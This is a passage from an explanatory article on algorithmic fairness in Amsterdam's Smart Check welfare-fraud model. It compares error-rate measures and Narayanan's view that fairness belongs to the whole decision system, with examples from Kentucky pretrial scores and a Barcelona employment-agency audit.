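The city's chosen measure, the false positive share, equals the share flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate. If both of those are equal across groups, the false positive share must be equal too, whatever the base rates. The city's measure was therefore compatible with the two alternatives that Lighthouse Reports presents as competing with it. Only the false positive rate has to differ between groups in the better model.

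Reweighting widened the gap in false discovery rates in Amsterdam, probably because of how it reduced wrongful flags against non-Dutch applicants. Flags against this group were already more reliable than flags against Dutch applicants. Reducing wrongful flags in a group usually means dropping the least certain flags, which makes the remaining ones even more reliable.

Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting also widened this gap. This increase was not mathematically inevitable. The city later said that its analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children, so it could not have noticed the change. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that correcting for migration background could leave bias against smaller groups, such as migrant women in certain postcodes.

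### Does fairness belong to the model or to the city?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and co-author of the online textbook on fairness and machine learning, would say that the city was asking the wrong question. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he argues that a model's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. If fairness means a pattern in a model's predictions, we can learn little about justice from it. Fairness could instead mean a property of the whole decision-making system, including the organisation, its staff, the people it judges and the society around them, but then nobody could assess it by looking at the model alone.

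In one of his examples, Kentucky judges began using risk scores to decide whom to release before trial. White defendants benefited more than black ones. This was because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in mixed urban areas did, not because the scores were more biased than the judges. Within the same county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups.

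Narayanan also objects that focusing on disparities draws attention away from other questions. Companies that sell hiring software advertise that it has passed bias audits, although there is little independent evidence that such software can predict job performance. He calls fairness corrections of this kind "a bandage for a bandage", because the software itself distracts from broken hiring processes. In welfare, he is particularly concerned about people who can neither get an explanation nor appeal.

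Much of what happened in Amsterdam supports him. In 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, called for an end to the project. It objected to possible discrimination, the use of so much personal data when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, and the lack of democratic control. Equalizing error rates would not have addressed the last two objections. Elected councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build a model to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied.

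The effect of a flag also depended on what staff did next. According to the Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision. Depending on how carefully the first employee checked, anywhere from none to many of the flagged applicants could have been spared an investigation.

An investigation is itself a burden, and an appeal against the final decision cannot undo the weeks of waiting or a home visit. Whom the model flagged therefore mattered directly, though other things mattered too. This makes the claim that a model's statistics have little to do with outcomes less convincing in Amsterdam's case.

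The city discovered the first model's bias through testing, before it harmed any applicant, and Groot Wassink decided to stop because of the pilot's results. For comparison, the city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which it might never have done without the project. It found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

Narayanan accepts part of this reply. He thinks fairness measures can be useful as diagnostics, but that nobody should treat them as constraints on a model, and he notes that bias is easier to quantify in a centralised automated system than in a traditional one. Amsterdam used the same measure in both ways. When the city used it as a constraint, the resulting model looked fair on the test data but then failed in the pilot. The city detected that failure within months by using the measure as a diagnostic.

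Measurement can also cover the process around a model. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona's public employment agency, where staff search a commercial platform for candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. She analysed about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022. Overall, men and women did equally well. But for jobs with mid-range salaries, women's chance of reaching a shortlist was 79% of men's, and the records contained no candidates aged 55 or over, although that age group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Staff kept no record of how they chose search terms, and the agency could not see how the platform matched candidates to jobs. An audit of the platform alone could have missed these disparities, which is Narayanan's point, but finding them still required statistics on the whole process.

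After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that this also meant accepting a biased process. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions, but by mid-2025 it had postponed the report several times.

In a 2024 draft letter to the council, the City of Amsterdam lists its safeguards against bias by staff, including training and a second person to check every decision. It also reports 301 complaints about how the welfare department treated people between 2021 and 2023. The city did not sort these complaints by type, and since 2020 it had recorded only four with the word "discrimination" in the description. Complaints are a poor substitute for the tests the city ran on Smart Check, because a woman whom a caseworker wrongly flags cannot know how many men with similar applications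 were not flagged.
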